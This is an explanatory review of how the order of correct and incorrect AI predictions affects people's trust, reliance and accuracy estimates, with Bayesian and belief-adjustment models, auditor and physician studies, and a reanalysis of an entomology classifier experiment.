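# How the order of correct and incorrect AI predictions affects expert judgement

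## What counts as an order effect when someone judges an AI's predictions?

People usually see an AI system's predictions one at a time and form an opinion of the system as they go. For example, two reviewers might check a program that names insects and spiders in photographs. Both see the same 40 images with the same labels, of which 19 are right and 21 are wrong (47.5% accuracy). One reviewer sees all the correct labels before the errors (correct-first order), and the other sees all the errors first (wrong-first order). By the end, both have seen the same evidence about the program. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) used this setup with a simulated classifier in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* to compare people trained in entomology with novices.

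Two people might disagree about the program because of temperament, so experiments compare groups. One group sees the program's correct predictions first, and the other sees the wrong ones first. An order effect is a difference between the groups' judgements that comes only from the sequence in which they saw the same items. In a primacy effect, earlier items weigh more in the final judgement than later ones, so the correct-first group ends with the higher opinion of the program. In a recency effect, later items weigh more, so the wrong-first group ends with the higher opinion.

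Research on order effects is much older than AI. According to the Bonn Institute, Lund showed in 1925 that arguments persuade more easily when they come at the beginning. The institute also describes a study in which observers thought a person considerably more intelligent after a good start, although the researchers had expected improvement to impress people more than decline. But early information doesn't always have more influence. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes the well-known finding that people like a stranger better when a list of adjectives about them begins with the flattering ones. It also reports that studies of how people judge cause and effect have found both primacy, where earlier information counts more, and recency, where later information does.

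### Neighbouring terms

Anchoring is narrower than primacy. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite Tversky and Kahneman's definition, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it to reach an estimate. If they adjust too little, the earliest items keep too much influence, which produces a primacy effect. Bond and colleagues treat anchoring as one possible explanation of primacy, alongside others that may operate at the same time. An anchor can also come from outside the sequence. A brochure that advertises 95% accuracy may pull both reviewers' estimates upwards without any order effect.

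A first impression is the opinion someone holds after the first few outputs. The wrong-first reviewer will justifiably have a bad impression of the AI by the tenth image, because every label so far was wrong. That impression becomes part of an order effect only if it still affects their judgement after the fortieth image.

The negativity effect means that one error changes a reviewer's judgement more than one correct output does, regardless of position. A reviewer could count every error double, early or late, and show no order effect. But the two effects may be linked. *Negative Info Sticks*, which reanalyses three published studies and adds two new experiments, reports that negative items affect later positive items more than positive items affect later negative ones. An early error would therefore influence how a reviewer judges later outputs more than an early success would.

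Researchers use the terms for order effects loosely. Nourani and colleagues use "ordering bias" and "first impressions" for the same manipulation. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, cite a 2021 paper with "anchoring bias" in its title as evidence on order effects. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call a belief "anchored" when it carries over from one task to the next. In their experiment, a belief about the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. This spillover between tasks can occur without people overweighting early items within a task. The safest way to tell what a study examined is therefore to look at what the researchers varied rather than the term they used.

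### Four measures

"Opinion of the system" has been doing too much work so far. Studies measure at least four different things:

- Trust is a person's stated belief that they can depend on the system, usually a rating on a scale.
- Reliance is what the person does with an output: accept it, reject it or move towards it.
- Perceived accuracy is the person's estimate of the share of outputs the system gets right.
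- Decision accuracy is how often the person's own final answers are correct.

An order effect might appear in one measure of how people judge an AI but not in another, and there is fairly good evidence that such measures can differ. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 psychology undergraduates discuss five questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. For some of the students, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. These students rated the frequency of the assistant's errors at 5.6 on a 7-point scale, and their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question, where the assistant again disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 61% of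 the time, compared with an average baseline of about 40% for switching by chance.

The students may have followed an adviser they distrusted partly because they had little confidence in their own answers. For the last question, Jones and colleagues chose one the student had felt least sure about, with confidence averaging 21%. Following the adviser did not help either. Across all conditions, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

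In daily life, convenience can keep people relying on AI even when they trust it little. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI is "terrible at math" but also remarked that at two in the morning there is nobody else to ask. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. Trust ratings therefore give some information about behaviour, but they are a poor substitute for measuring it.

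The same gap appears when researchers vary order itself. Pesenti and colleagues asked 359 people recruited online to check where a fictitious model had located faces in blurred photographs. Participants who saw most of the model's errors in the first half were slightly less likely to accept its wrong answers on difficult images, but their questionnaire answers about the model hardly differed from those of other participants. The questionnaire averaged perceived accuracy and trust into a single score, so it could not show whether order affected only one of them, or affected both in opposite directions that cancelled out.

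Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Of the 40 insect labels, 21 are wrong and 19 are correct, so a reviewer who accepts them all over-relies 21 times, and one who rejects them all under-relies 19 times. A reviewer can also judge the program's accuracy correctly and still rely on it badly. For example, she might estimate its accuracy at exactly 47.5% and accept 19 labels, of which 9 are correct and 10 are wrong. She has then rejected the other 10 correct labels, so her verdicts are right on 20 of the 40 images, the number she could expect to get by tossing a coin.

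*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that high trust goes with over-reliance and low trust with under-reliance. But what counts as over-reliance depends on the definition. Suppose a reviewer misidentifies a beetle, then sees the AI make the same mistake, and keeps her answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show that the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance, while a newer one excludes it because the advice didn't change her answer. To tell such cases apart, a study has to record the person's answer before showing the AI's output, as 20 of the 22 studies in their review did.

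### Who is an expert

For this subject, an expert is someone who can see that an output is wrong without being told. Job titles and degrees are proxies for that ability. Nourani and colleagues classed people with at least one year of university coursework in entomology as experienced, and people with little or no familiarity with it as novices. Other researchers class students of a field as novices, so the "experts" in one study may count as novices in another.

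The ability to recognise errors matters because the order of predictions can only affect people who notice which ones are wrong. Someone who cannot tell a metalmark butterfly from a brown argus would see forty plausible labels whether the correct or the wrong predictions came first, so the two sequences would look much the same. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might respond as their experienced participants did if they could judge errors correctly.

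Feedback can give lay people information that experts would already have. Jones and colleagues' undergraduates scored 49% on the initial two-option questions, about what they would get by guessing, so they had little chance of spotting the assistant's errors on their own. When they were given the right answers afterwards, they came to follow a reliable assistant more than an unreliable one. Without feedback they did not, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. An order effect among lay people who receive the correct answers is therefore evidence about people with the relevant information, but it doesn't show how experts would behave. Direct evidence on experts is scarce, since by Raees and Papangelis's count 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants.

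### When order should make no difference

To call an order effect a bias, one needs a standard for what a sensible reviewer would conclude. The usual standard is Bayesian. Let p be the probability that the system gets any given output right, and suppose that p never changes and that, given p, the outputs are independent. A reviewer with no prior opinion treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior). Each correct output multiplies the plausibility of a value by p, and each error multiplies it by 1 − p. After 19 correct labels and 21 errors the result is proportional to

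p¹⁹ × (1 − p)²¹

and a product does not depend on the sequence of its factors. The mean of this distribution is (19 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 20/42, or about 0.476. It differs a little from the raw 0.475 because the uniform prior acts like two imagined outputs, one right and one wrong. Biswas and colleagues call the general property path independence. Only the totals matter.

The route to 0.476 does depend on the order:

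| Images seen | Estimate, correct-first | Estimate, wrong-first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11/12 = 0.917 | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| 20 | 20/22 = 0.909 | 1/22 = 0.045 |
| 30 | 20/32 = 0.625 | 10/32 = 0.313 |
| 40 | 20/42 = 0.476 | 20/42 = 0.476 |

Studies that collect ratings throughout a session, as Nourani and colleagues did after every five images, can therefore find a difference between orders even when reviewers are unbiased. The ideal reviewer's eight estimates average 0.75 when the correct predictions come first and 0.21 when the wrong ones do. If the AI's accuracy is fixed, comparing only the judgements made after the last item avoids this problem.

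A reviewer can also depart from the ideal in several ways without order affecting her final estimate. If she expected a good system, as if she had already seen 8 correct outputs and 2 errors, she finishes at 27/50 = 0.54 in either order. If she instead counts every error twice, she finishes at 20/63, about 0.317, in either order. Learning too slowly does not create an order effect either. Biswas and colleagues found that 240 US adults, working with a simulated assistant of fixed accuracy on each task, moved their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A reviewer who took exactly half of each Bayesian step would end at 0.488 in either order. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* makes the same point with a different model. In that model, giving all new evidence too much or too little weight does not create an order effect, but giving too little weight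 to existing beliefs creates recency.

### When recent outputs deserve more weight

Reviewers who see the same labels in different orders can reasonably reach very different estimates if the system changes partway through. A developer may release an update, or the images may start to come from a different camera. Suppose someone replaced the classifier after image 20 and told the reviewers, so that only the last 20 labels bear on the current program. In the correct-first order, all 20 are wrong, and the estimate is 1/22 = 0.045. In the wrong-first order, 19 of the 20 are right, and the estimate is 20/22 = 0.909.

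More often nobody announces a change, and the reviewer only suspects that one is possible. A simple way to allow for this is to give older evidence less weight. For example, each output could count 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so that a label ten images back has about a third of the weight of the latest, while the two imagined outputs of the prior keep their full weight. In the correct-first order, the 21 recent errors then have a total weight of 8.91 and the 19 older correct labels only 0.95. The estimate is (1 + 0.95) / (2 + 9.85), or about 0.16. The wrong-first order gives 0.81. With a factor of 0.98, the two estimates are 0.38 and 0.57. How much more the recent labels should count depends on how quickly the reviewer thinks the system might change, which the 40 labels can't determine beforehand.

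Giving old and new outcomes equal weight also has a drawback, which *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* demonstrates: beliefs adjust slowly when failures suddenly become more frequent. After 19 straight successes, a reviewer who weighs all outcomes equally needs 20 errors before she thinks failure is more likely than success. In the correct-first order, she would reach that point at image 39.

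A recency effect is therefore hard to classify without knowing what the participants believed about the system and what the researchers asked them. The share of these 40 labels that were correct is 47.5% whether or not the classifier changed halfway, so giving recent labels more weight when estimating that share is an error. The chance that the next label will be correct can depend on whether the classifier changed, so giving recent labels more weight can be reasonable when estimating that chance. Nourani and colleagues asked for the system's accuracy as a percentage, while Biswas and colleagues asked about the next trial. People do seem to lean on recent outcomes more than they should. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* found predictions pulled towards the latest outcomes in a task where the underlying probability stayed constant.

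Primacy is harder to justify, because drift in a system's accuracy is no reason to favour the oldest evidence. A reviewer would need some further belief, such as that the early images were a more representative sample. Bayesian models can accommodate beliefs that make order matter, and *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* derives order effects from what respondents already believe about how two questions are connected. But the belief has to be plausible in the specific case. With the insect labels, if the program's accuracy is fixed and the reviewers know that it is fixed, a gap between their final estimates in either direction is a bias. If the program did break down at image 20, two reviewers who both finish at 0.476 have failed to detect the change.

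## How can the same predictions in a different order lead to a different judgement?

People who form an opinion as they go adjust their current opinion each time they see new evidence. If the size of each adjustment depends on the opinion they held just before it, the same predictions in a different order can lead to a different final opinion. Hogarth and Einhorn built their belief-adjustment model (1992) on this idea, and most research on order effects in professional judgement since then has used the model.

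### The belief-adjustment model

In the model, the current opinion is an anchor, and each new item of evidence moves it:

new opinion = old opinion + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

The opinion is a number S between 0 and 1. When people ask whether an item counts for or against a claim, the reference point is zero and the item has a positive or negative value. A negative item has a weight proportional to S, and a positive item has a weight proportional to 1 − S. *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes how, under this contrast effect, a higher current belief is lowered more by negative information and raised less by positive information.

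A simple version for AI outputs treats all correct outputs as equally good and all errors as equally bad. Let S be a reviewer's trust in the program. After a correct output it becomes S + b(1 − S), so she closes a fraction b of the gap to full trust. After an error it becomes S − aS, so she loses a fraction a of the trust she had. With S = 0.5 at the start and a = b = 0.3, four outputs give these values:

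| Sequence | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct, wrong, wrong | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.529 | 0.370 |
| Wrong, wrong, correct, correct | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.472 | 0.630 |

The reviewer who sees incorrect predictions first ends with much more trust than the one who sees correct predictions first. This is a recency effect, and the contrast effect causes it. The first error lowers trust by 0.15 if it comes at the start, but by about 0.23 if it follows two correct predictions.

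The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Take one correct output and one error. If the correct output comes first, trust ends at

(1 − a)(S + b(1 − S)) = (1 − a)(1 − b)S + b − ab

If the error comes first, trust ends at

(1 − a)S + b(1 − (1 − a)S) = (1 − a)(1 − b)S + b

The second result is higher by ab, which is 0.09 here, whatever trust was at the start. An error removes a fraction of all existing trust, so it reduces the gain from a correct output only if it comes after that output.

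Outputs after the pair shrink the difference but never change its sign, because each correct output multiplies it by 1 − b and each error multiplies it by 1 − a. Four swaps of neighbouring outputs turn the first sequence in the table into the second. Each swap raises final trust, and the four increases add up to the 0.26 difference in final trust between the two sequences.

In this model, giving errors more weight than successes does not by itself make early errors do lasting damage. Suppose the reviewer is three times as sensitive to errors as to correct outputs, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The correct-first sequence now ends at 0.109 and the wrong-first sequence at 0.411. The negativity effect has lowered both results, but the wrong-first reviewer still has the higher opinion. Since ab is positive whenever both sensitivities are, a negativity effect cannot produce primacy without some further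 mechanism.

The order effect disappears if all the evidence points the same way. Two correct outputs of different strength, b₁ and b₂, multiply the gap to full trust by (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), whichever comes first. Ibrahim and Shehata predict strong recency for mixed information and no order effect for consistent information. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with inconsistent evidence, and more of it when the items were further apart in value. That fits the ab result, because stronger items mean a larger a and b. The recency remained even after the researchers trained participants to understand the task.

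### Length of the series and timing of the judgement

With 40 outputs, the simple version gives implausible results. If a = b = 0.3, a reviewer who sees 19 correct labels and then 21 errors ends with trust of about 0.001, while one who sees the errors first ends at about 0.999. Neither reviewer should be that certain about a program that failed 21 times and succeeded 19 times. With sensitivities of only 0.02, they end at a more believable 0.43 and 0.54. Real people might start out fairly sensitive and become less so as they see more outputs.

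Hogarth and Einhorn made a similar assumption about long series. They treated roughly 2 to 12 items as short and 17 or more as long, and argued that people become less sensitive to new evidence as a series goes on. They also distinguished two ways of responding. In step-by-step responding, people give a judgement after every item. In end-of-sequence responding, they give one judgement after the last. For mixed evidence the predictions are:

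| Series | Step-by-step | End-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Tendency towards primacy | Tendency towards primacy |

When people judge only at the end of a sequence, primacy can arise because they may anchor on the first item and then adjust once for the rest. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and a reviewer's trust rises to 0.65 after a correct first output. At the end she moves 30% of the way from 0.65 towards the overall share of 0.5, finishing at 0.605. If the first output had been wrong, she would have started from 0.35 and finished at 0.395.

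Complex items undo this, because they are hard to keep in mind until the end. People instead adjust their opinion after each item, even though they haven't yet been asked for a judgement. In the model, complexity covers both the amount of information in each item and the person's familiarity with the task, according to *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017). The same photograph of a beetle might therefore be simple for an entomologist but complex for a novice, who would be more likely to show recency.

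The 40 insect labels count as a long series by this standard, which makes primacy more likely under the model. But Nourani and colleagues collected a rating after every five images, which is closer to step-by-step responding and might keep people attentive for longer. The model gives no firm prediction for a long series with regular ratings.

Experiments on cause and effect, like AI review, show people a stream of separate cases. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes the usual design, in which a cause makes an effect more likely in the first half and less likely in the second, so that its average influence is zero. A positive final judgement then indicates primacy. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment by López and colleagues in which people rated the link between a symptom and a disease more highly when the cases supporting it came last.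 But Yates and Curley had found primacy in 1986, when they asked people to judge how two things varied together. Evidently, seeing a long stream of cases doesn't by itself determine whether the early or late ones have more influence.

### What it takes to produce primacy

To see when early outputs win, it helps to let the sensitivity vary with position. Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for tasks where people compare each item with their current opinion, and a simplified rule of that kind is

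S + w(x − S)

where x is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an error. The reviewer moves a fraction w of the way towards the latest outcome. If w stays at 0.3, this is the rule from the worked example with a = b = 0.3. An output's share in the final opinion is its own weight multiplied by 1 − w for every output that comes later. Here are three ways w might change over four outputs, starting from S = 0.5:

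| Weights on outputs 1 to 4 | Share of first output | Share of last output | Final trust, correct-first | Final trust, wrong-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.103 | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.634 | 0.366 |

Constant weights produce a recency effect. The weights in the second row follow the formula w = 1/(k + 2) at the k-th output and produce no order effect. They describe the unbiased reviewer from the previous section, who adjusts her judgement less each time because she has already seen more evidence. The weights in the third row halve at every step, which produces a primacy effect.

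Two neighbouring outputs have equal shares when 1/w goes up by exactly 1 from the first to the second, as in the sequence 3, 4, 5, 6. If 1/w goes up by more than 1 at every step, earlier outputs count for more. If it goes up by less, later ones do. A reviewer whose weights fall from 0.30 to 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24 is paying less attention each time, but she still shows recency, because the last output has a share of 0.24 and the first only 0.12. Tiredness therefore explains primacy only if it makes a reviewer's weights fall faster than an unbiased reviewer's would.

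Primacy can also arise without a general loss of sensitivity, if a bad start changes how the reviewer treats correct outputs. Suppose she attributes later successes to luck after seeing two errors, and b falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The wrong-first sequence then ends at 0.319, below the 0.370 of the correct-first sequence. The discount has to be severe because it must outweigh the recency that the contrast effect produces. The order effect reverses only when b drops below about 0.086, less than a third of its original value. If b falls only to 0.1, the wrong-first sequence still ends slightly higher, at 0.388.

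If a good start also makes the reviewer excuse later errors, a smaller discount is enough to produce a primacy effect. When the two sensitivities to contrary evidence fall together, the effect appears once they drop below about 0.186. *Negative Info Sticks* reports that early negative items have a stronger influence, so most people would probably fall between the two calculations, and a primacy effect would then require quite strong discounting.

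### Why people might weigh early or late outputs more

The simplest psychological explanation for why later predictions get less weight is that people look carefully at the first few and less carefully at the rest. This should affect correct and incorrect predictions alike, and get worse as the series gets longer. Asking for a judgement after every prediction should help, since people then have to look at each one.

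Another explanation is confirmation, where people who have formed an opinion look for evidence that supports it and find fault with evidence that doesn't. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes how the first information can steer people's attention and narrow their view of later information. It mentions an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. If that carries over to AI, asking reviewers for early ratings could strengthen primacy by committing them to an opinion. Under the attention account, the same ratings should weaken primacy.

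A different comparison could separate the two accounts. Researchers could show two groups the same run of errors at the end of a long series, after one group has seen only correct outputs and the other an even mixture of correct and incorrect ones. If attention is the problem, both groups should be equally insensitive to the late errors. If confirmation is the problem, the group that saw the mixture should take the errors more seriously, because it never formed a firm opinion to defend. The researchers would have to allow for the groups' different levels of trust before the late errors, since the contrast effect alone makes an error reduce trust more when trust is high.

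In the reinterpretation account, people notice the later evidence but change their minds about what it means. *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* (Adelman) describes research with experienced Patriot air defence officers, who worked alone and in pairs in a US Army missile-defence simulator. The same information in a different order could lead them to a different conclusion. They gave more weight to earlier information (primacy) when they could explain away the most recent information, and more weight to the most recent information (recency) when they could not.

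This would make the type of late error important to someone reviewing an insect classifier. If the early predictions were correct, she might excuse a wrong label on a blurred photograph of a moth, but would find it harder to excuse a spider labelled as a honeybee in a sharp one. Expertise could make her more or less forgiving, since an entomologist knows which species are hard to tell apart and which mistakes no competent identifier would make.

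*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) offers a more unusual explanation, which borrows the mathematics of quantum theory with no claim that anything quantum happens in the brain. The model represents a belief as an arrow in a space, and each point of view as a set of axes in that space. Considering a piece of evidence means projecting the arrow onto the axes of the relevant point of view. If two pieces of evidence call for different axes, the order of the projections changes the result. If they use the same axes, the model reduces to ordinary probability and order has no effect.

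The researchers compared this model with two older ones on data from 291 people, who judged the guilt of defendants in fictitious criminal cases before and after hearing from each side. All the models had the same number of parameters, and the quantum model fitted best, but a good fit is weak evidence that people really switch viewpoints this way. On this account, one would also expect little or no order effect in AI review, because a run of insect labels is all evidence of the same kind and gives a reviewer little reason to change her point of view from one label to the next.

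### Evidence from physicians, auditors and other professionals

In a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues, summarised in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, 315 physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection. They did not use AI. After learning of her complaint, they gave an average estimate of 0.67. Some then read her history and physical examination findings, followed by the laboratory results. Others read the same information with the laboratory results first.

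| Order | Complaint only | After second item | After third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory, then history and examination | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The final estimates differed by 8 percentage points (p = 0.03), which is a recency effect. The simple model describes these averages quite well. The laboratory results lowered the estimate by 34% of its current value when they came first and by 35% when they came last, so a is almost constant. b varied more, since the history and examination closed 33% of the gap to certainty in one order and 27% in the other. With a and b taken from the first row alone, the model predicts a difference of ab, or about 0.12, somewhat more than the 0.08 that Bergus and colleagues observed.

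Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence can move a probability by more or fewer percentage points depending on where it starts, so the larger drop from 0.78 than from 0.67 is not in itself a bias. Changes in odds are a fairer comparison. The history and examination multiplied the average odds of infection by nearly the same amount in both orders, about 1.75 when they came first and 1.83 when they came last. The laboratory results divided the odds by 2.6 when they came first and by 3.4 when they came last. Most of the order effect therefore seems to come from physicians giving the laboratory results more weight when they came last. These figures are calculated from group averages for a single case, so they can't show how any one physician reasoned.

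Much of the other evidence comes from auditors, because they examine a company's records piece by piece and revise their opinion as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) was an early application of the model to auditors, and Pietsch and Messier's review counts it among the studies showing recency. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* (1996) used almost the same design as the worked example above. Its 57 auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable items about a company's internal controls, with either the favourable or the unfavourable pair first. After each item they revised their belief that the controls could prevent material errors, and they too showed recency.

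It is much less clear whether experience protects people. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency. In a 1993 study by Kennedy, described by Pietsch and Messier, auditors and MBA students gave a single judgement at the end on whether a company could stay in business. The students showed recency and the auditors did not. This fits the model if the task was simple for the auditors and complex for the students.

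However, experience did not reduce auditors' recency when Arnold and colleagues (2000) gave them a large amount of information. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who responded to what the client wanted instead.

The literature review *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) concluded, according to Pietsch and Messier, that recency in short series is related more to effort than to experience. Kennedy's study supports this, since recency shrank when she required people to justify their judgements. Pietsch and Messier suggested that moderate time pressure might also reduce recency by making people try harder, while severe pressure would force them back into adjusting their judgement item by item. They posed this as a research question and noted that nobody in accounting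 had yet tested how time pressure changes order effects.

Practice with feedback may not reduce order effects much either. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants used each plane's route and identification signal to classify it as hostile or commercial. They stated their belief about each plane and then received feedback. Order effects persisted, and the results generally matched Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

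All these people were judging a patient, a company or a plane, whereas someone who reviews an AI is judging a source of advice and may have to remember its record over dozens of cases. The closest study without AI is *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*. Its 38 participants, who had some clinical experience, evaluated eight cases with a suggested diagnosis for each. Half saw the correct suggestions first and half saw the incorrect ones first. The average diagnostic score was 2.87 in the correct-first group and 2.66 in the incorrect-first group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

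The researchers concluded that earlier suggestions had not changed people's tendency to accept later ones. But with 19 people in each group, the study could have missed a fair-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from its figures, is roughly −0.2 to 0.6, and the upper end is more than a fifth of the average score. Participants' trust in the source of the suggestions could also have changed without affecting the scores, which measured how well they evaluated the diagnoses.

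## Do experts judge an AI differently when its errors come first?

Experts probably do, but the best evidence is a single experiment in which 55 people with some training in entomology reviewed a simulated insect classifier. Nourani and colleagues found in 2020 that these people thought less of the classifier when its errors came first, and that order made no clear difference to novices. Some of their measures would have differed between the two orders even if everyone had judged the classifier without bias, so the choice of measure matters a good deal.

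### The entomology experiment

Nourani and colleagues recruited 116 people in two separate groups. The novices were university students, mostly in computing subjects, and the trained participants were students and practitioners in entomology or related fields. The researchers dropped five people because of data errors or signs of inattention. That left 27 trained people who saw the errors first and 28 people in each of the other three combinations of training and order.

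The team's entomologist supplied the 40 photographs, which included animals that were easy and hard to identify so that the task would be fair to novices. She also wrote the labels and highlighted the parts of each image that she would use to identify the animal, so even a wrong label came with sensible-looking evidence.

For each image, participants rated whether the highlighting was appropriate and how confident they were that the label was correct. After every five images, they rated their trust in the program from 1 to 7, based on everything they had seen so far. At the end, they filled in a longer trust questionnaire, estimated the program's accuracy as a percentage, and described in their own words how its accuracy and their trust had changed. The online session took about 20 minutes.

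The main results are F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. A larger F means a clearer difference. The interaction column shows whether order affected trained participants and novices differently. Where the table gives no p-value, p was below 0.001.

| Measure | Training, F(1,107) | Order, F(1,107) | Interaction, F(1,107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trust ratings | 39.07 | 17.66 | 26.14 |
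| Change from first to last trust rating | 17.58 | 39.02 | 39.02 |
| Error in perceived accuracy | 76.88 | 14.48 | 13.13 |
| Closing trust questionnaire | 87.84 | 3.75 (p = 0.055) | 2.10 (p = 0.149) |

Trained people who saw the errors first trusted the program less on average than each of the other three groups did. Trust fell among trained people who saw the correct labels first, and it changed more than in any other group. They also gave higher estimates of the program's accuracy than the trained people who saw the errors first. Novices overestimated its accuracy whichever order they saw, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly between orders.

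The written comments are consistent with this. Of the 28 trained people in the correct-first group, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen. In the wrong-first group, where the program improved halfway through, only 8 of 27 reported a rise in trust. Another 11 said they distrusted the program regardless of any change, and 5 said their trust had gone down. One person in this group noticed that the later labels were much better, but had already found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to trust the program.

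That comment may help explain why early errors might have a lasting effect. This participant noticed the AI's improvement and discounted it, whereas someone who had stopped paying attention would have missed it. The other participants may have been different, and all of them described their trust from memory after the task had ended.

### Why average trust is weak evidence

Nourani and colleagues say the difference in average trust supports their hypothesis that a positive first impression leads to higher overall trust. But that average includes ratings made early on, when the two groups had seen different evidence, so even the unbiased reviewer described earlier would report higher average trust when the correct predictions came first.

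Average trust can be higher in the correct-first group whether reviewers show primacy, recency or no order bias. In the four-output example of the belief-adjustment model, recency leaves the reviewer with less trust after the correct-first sequence than after the error-first one, but her average trust over the four judgements is still higher in the correct-first sequence (0.576 against 0.424).

The change in trust from the first rating to the last has a similar problem. An unbiased reviewer's estimate should fall a lot when the errors come last and rise a lot when they come first, so order will affect this measure in anyone who notices the errors. But unbiased judgement doesn't explain why the wrong-first group's trust rose so little. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to a lasting negative first impression.

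A negativity effect could also produce it. The following table shows three reviewers' estimates after 5 and 40 images. All three start with no opinion but weight errors differently.

| How the reviewer counts an error | Correct-first, image 5 to image 40 | Wrong-first, image 5 to image 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.857 to 0.476 (falls by 0.38) | 0.143 to 0.476 (rises by 0.33) |
| Twice | 0.857 to 0.317 (falls by 0.54) | 0.083 to 0.317 (rises by 0.23) |
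| Four times | 0.857 to 0.190 (falls by 0.67) | 0.045 to 0.190 (rises by 0.15) |

The reviewer who counts each error four times loses a lot of trust in one order and regains little in the other, much like the trained participants. But she reaches 0.190 in both orders, so she shows no order effect. If errors count for more than successes, we would expect trust to fall quickly and recover slowly whatever order they come in.

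The most useful comparison for trust would be between the two groups' final ratings. Nourani and colleagues plot the average rating at each of the eight points. They report that trained people in the correct-first group started with higher trust, which then declined, while the wrong-first group's trust started low, rose slightly and remained relatively low. But they ran statistical tests only on the average and the change, not on whether the correct-first group still had more trust at the end.

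### Judgements made at the end

Perceived accuracy avoids this problem. Participants estimated it once, after the last image, and the correct answer was 47.5% for everyone. All three reviewers in the table above would give the same estimate in both orders. The trained participants gave higher estimates when they saw the correct labels first, and the difference was highly significant. This is the experiment's best evidence of primacy.

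A belief that the program had changed halfway through doesn't explain the result either, because it would have moved the estimates towards the later labels.

Order had no significant effect on the closing trust questionnaire, but that test averages over trained people and novices. If order has no effect on novices, including them halves the average difference and makes an effect among trained people harder to detect.

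The published F values make it possible to work out roughly how large the difference was among trained people alone. With four groups of equal size n, the gap between the two orders among trained people, in standard deviations, is

(√F for order + √F for interaction) / √n

and the gap among novices is the same expression with a minus sign in place of the plus. This holds as long as trained people showed the larger gap and gave the higher ratings in the correct-first order. The groups here had about 27.75 people on average. In the next table, a positive number means that the correct-first group gave the higher rating.

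| Measure | Gap among trained people | Gap among novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Perceived accuracy | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Closing trust questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The follow-up tests confirm that the gap among trained people ran in this direction for average trust and perceived accuracy, but for the questionnaire the direction is an assumption. If the assumption is right, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations would have been significant in a test of trained people alone (t of about 2.4, p of about 0.02). The questionnaire therefore doesn't rule out an effect of order on their trust, but it doesn't establish one either, because the interaction was not significant and Nourani and colleagues didn't plan or run this comparison.

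The gap was smaller in the two measures taken at the end than in average trust, as one would expect if part of the difference in average trust came only from how trust changed along the way. The gap was also much smaller on the questionnaire than in perceived accuracy, even though participants answered both at about the same time. Perhaps people who had watched the program misname 21 animals hesitated to call it trustworthy, however well it had started. On the questionnaire, training mattered far more than order. By the same method, novices trusted the program about 1.8 standard deviations more than trained people did.

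For the change in trust, the F value is 39.02 for both order and the interaction. This may be a copying error, but the two values would also be equal if the two orders produced exactly the same average change in trust among novices. That could well have happened, since there were 28 novices in each order and they gave whole-number ratings. In either case, the follow-up tests would stand because they compare the groups directly.

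### Did early errors do harm, or did early successes help?

Every participant in Nourani and colleagues' experiment saw one of two extreme sequences, and no group saw correct and wrong labels mixed together. The experiment can therefore show that the two sequences led to different judgements, but not whether early errors made people too harsh, early successes made them too generous, or both. Nourani and colleagues nevertheless put most emphasis on the harm that early errors do to trust.

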